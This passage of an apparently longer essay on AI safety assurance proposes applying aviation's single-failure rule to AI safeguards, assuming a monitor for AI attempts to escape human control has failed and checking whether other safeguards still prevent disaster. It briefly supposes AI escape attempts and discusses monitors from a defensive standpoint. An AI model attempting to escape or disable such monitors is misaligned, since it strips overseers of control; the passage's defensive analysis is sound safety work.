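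Developers would therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as smaller failures and tests of separate safeguards. They could also adopt aviation's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. To apply it, a developer would assume that one safeguard, such as the monitor for attempts to escape human control, has failed and check that the others would still prevent a disaster. The developer would not need to estimate how often the monitor fails, but would have to find out whether one flaw could disable several safeguards at once.
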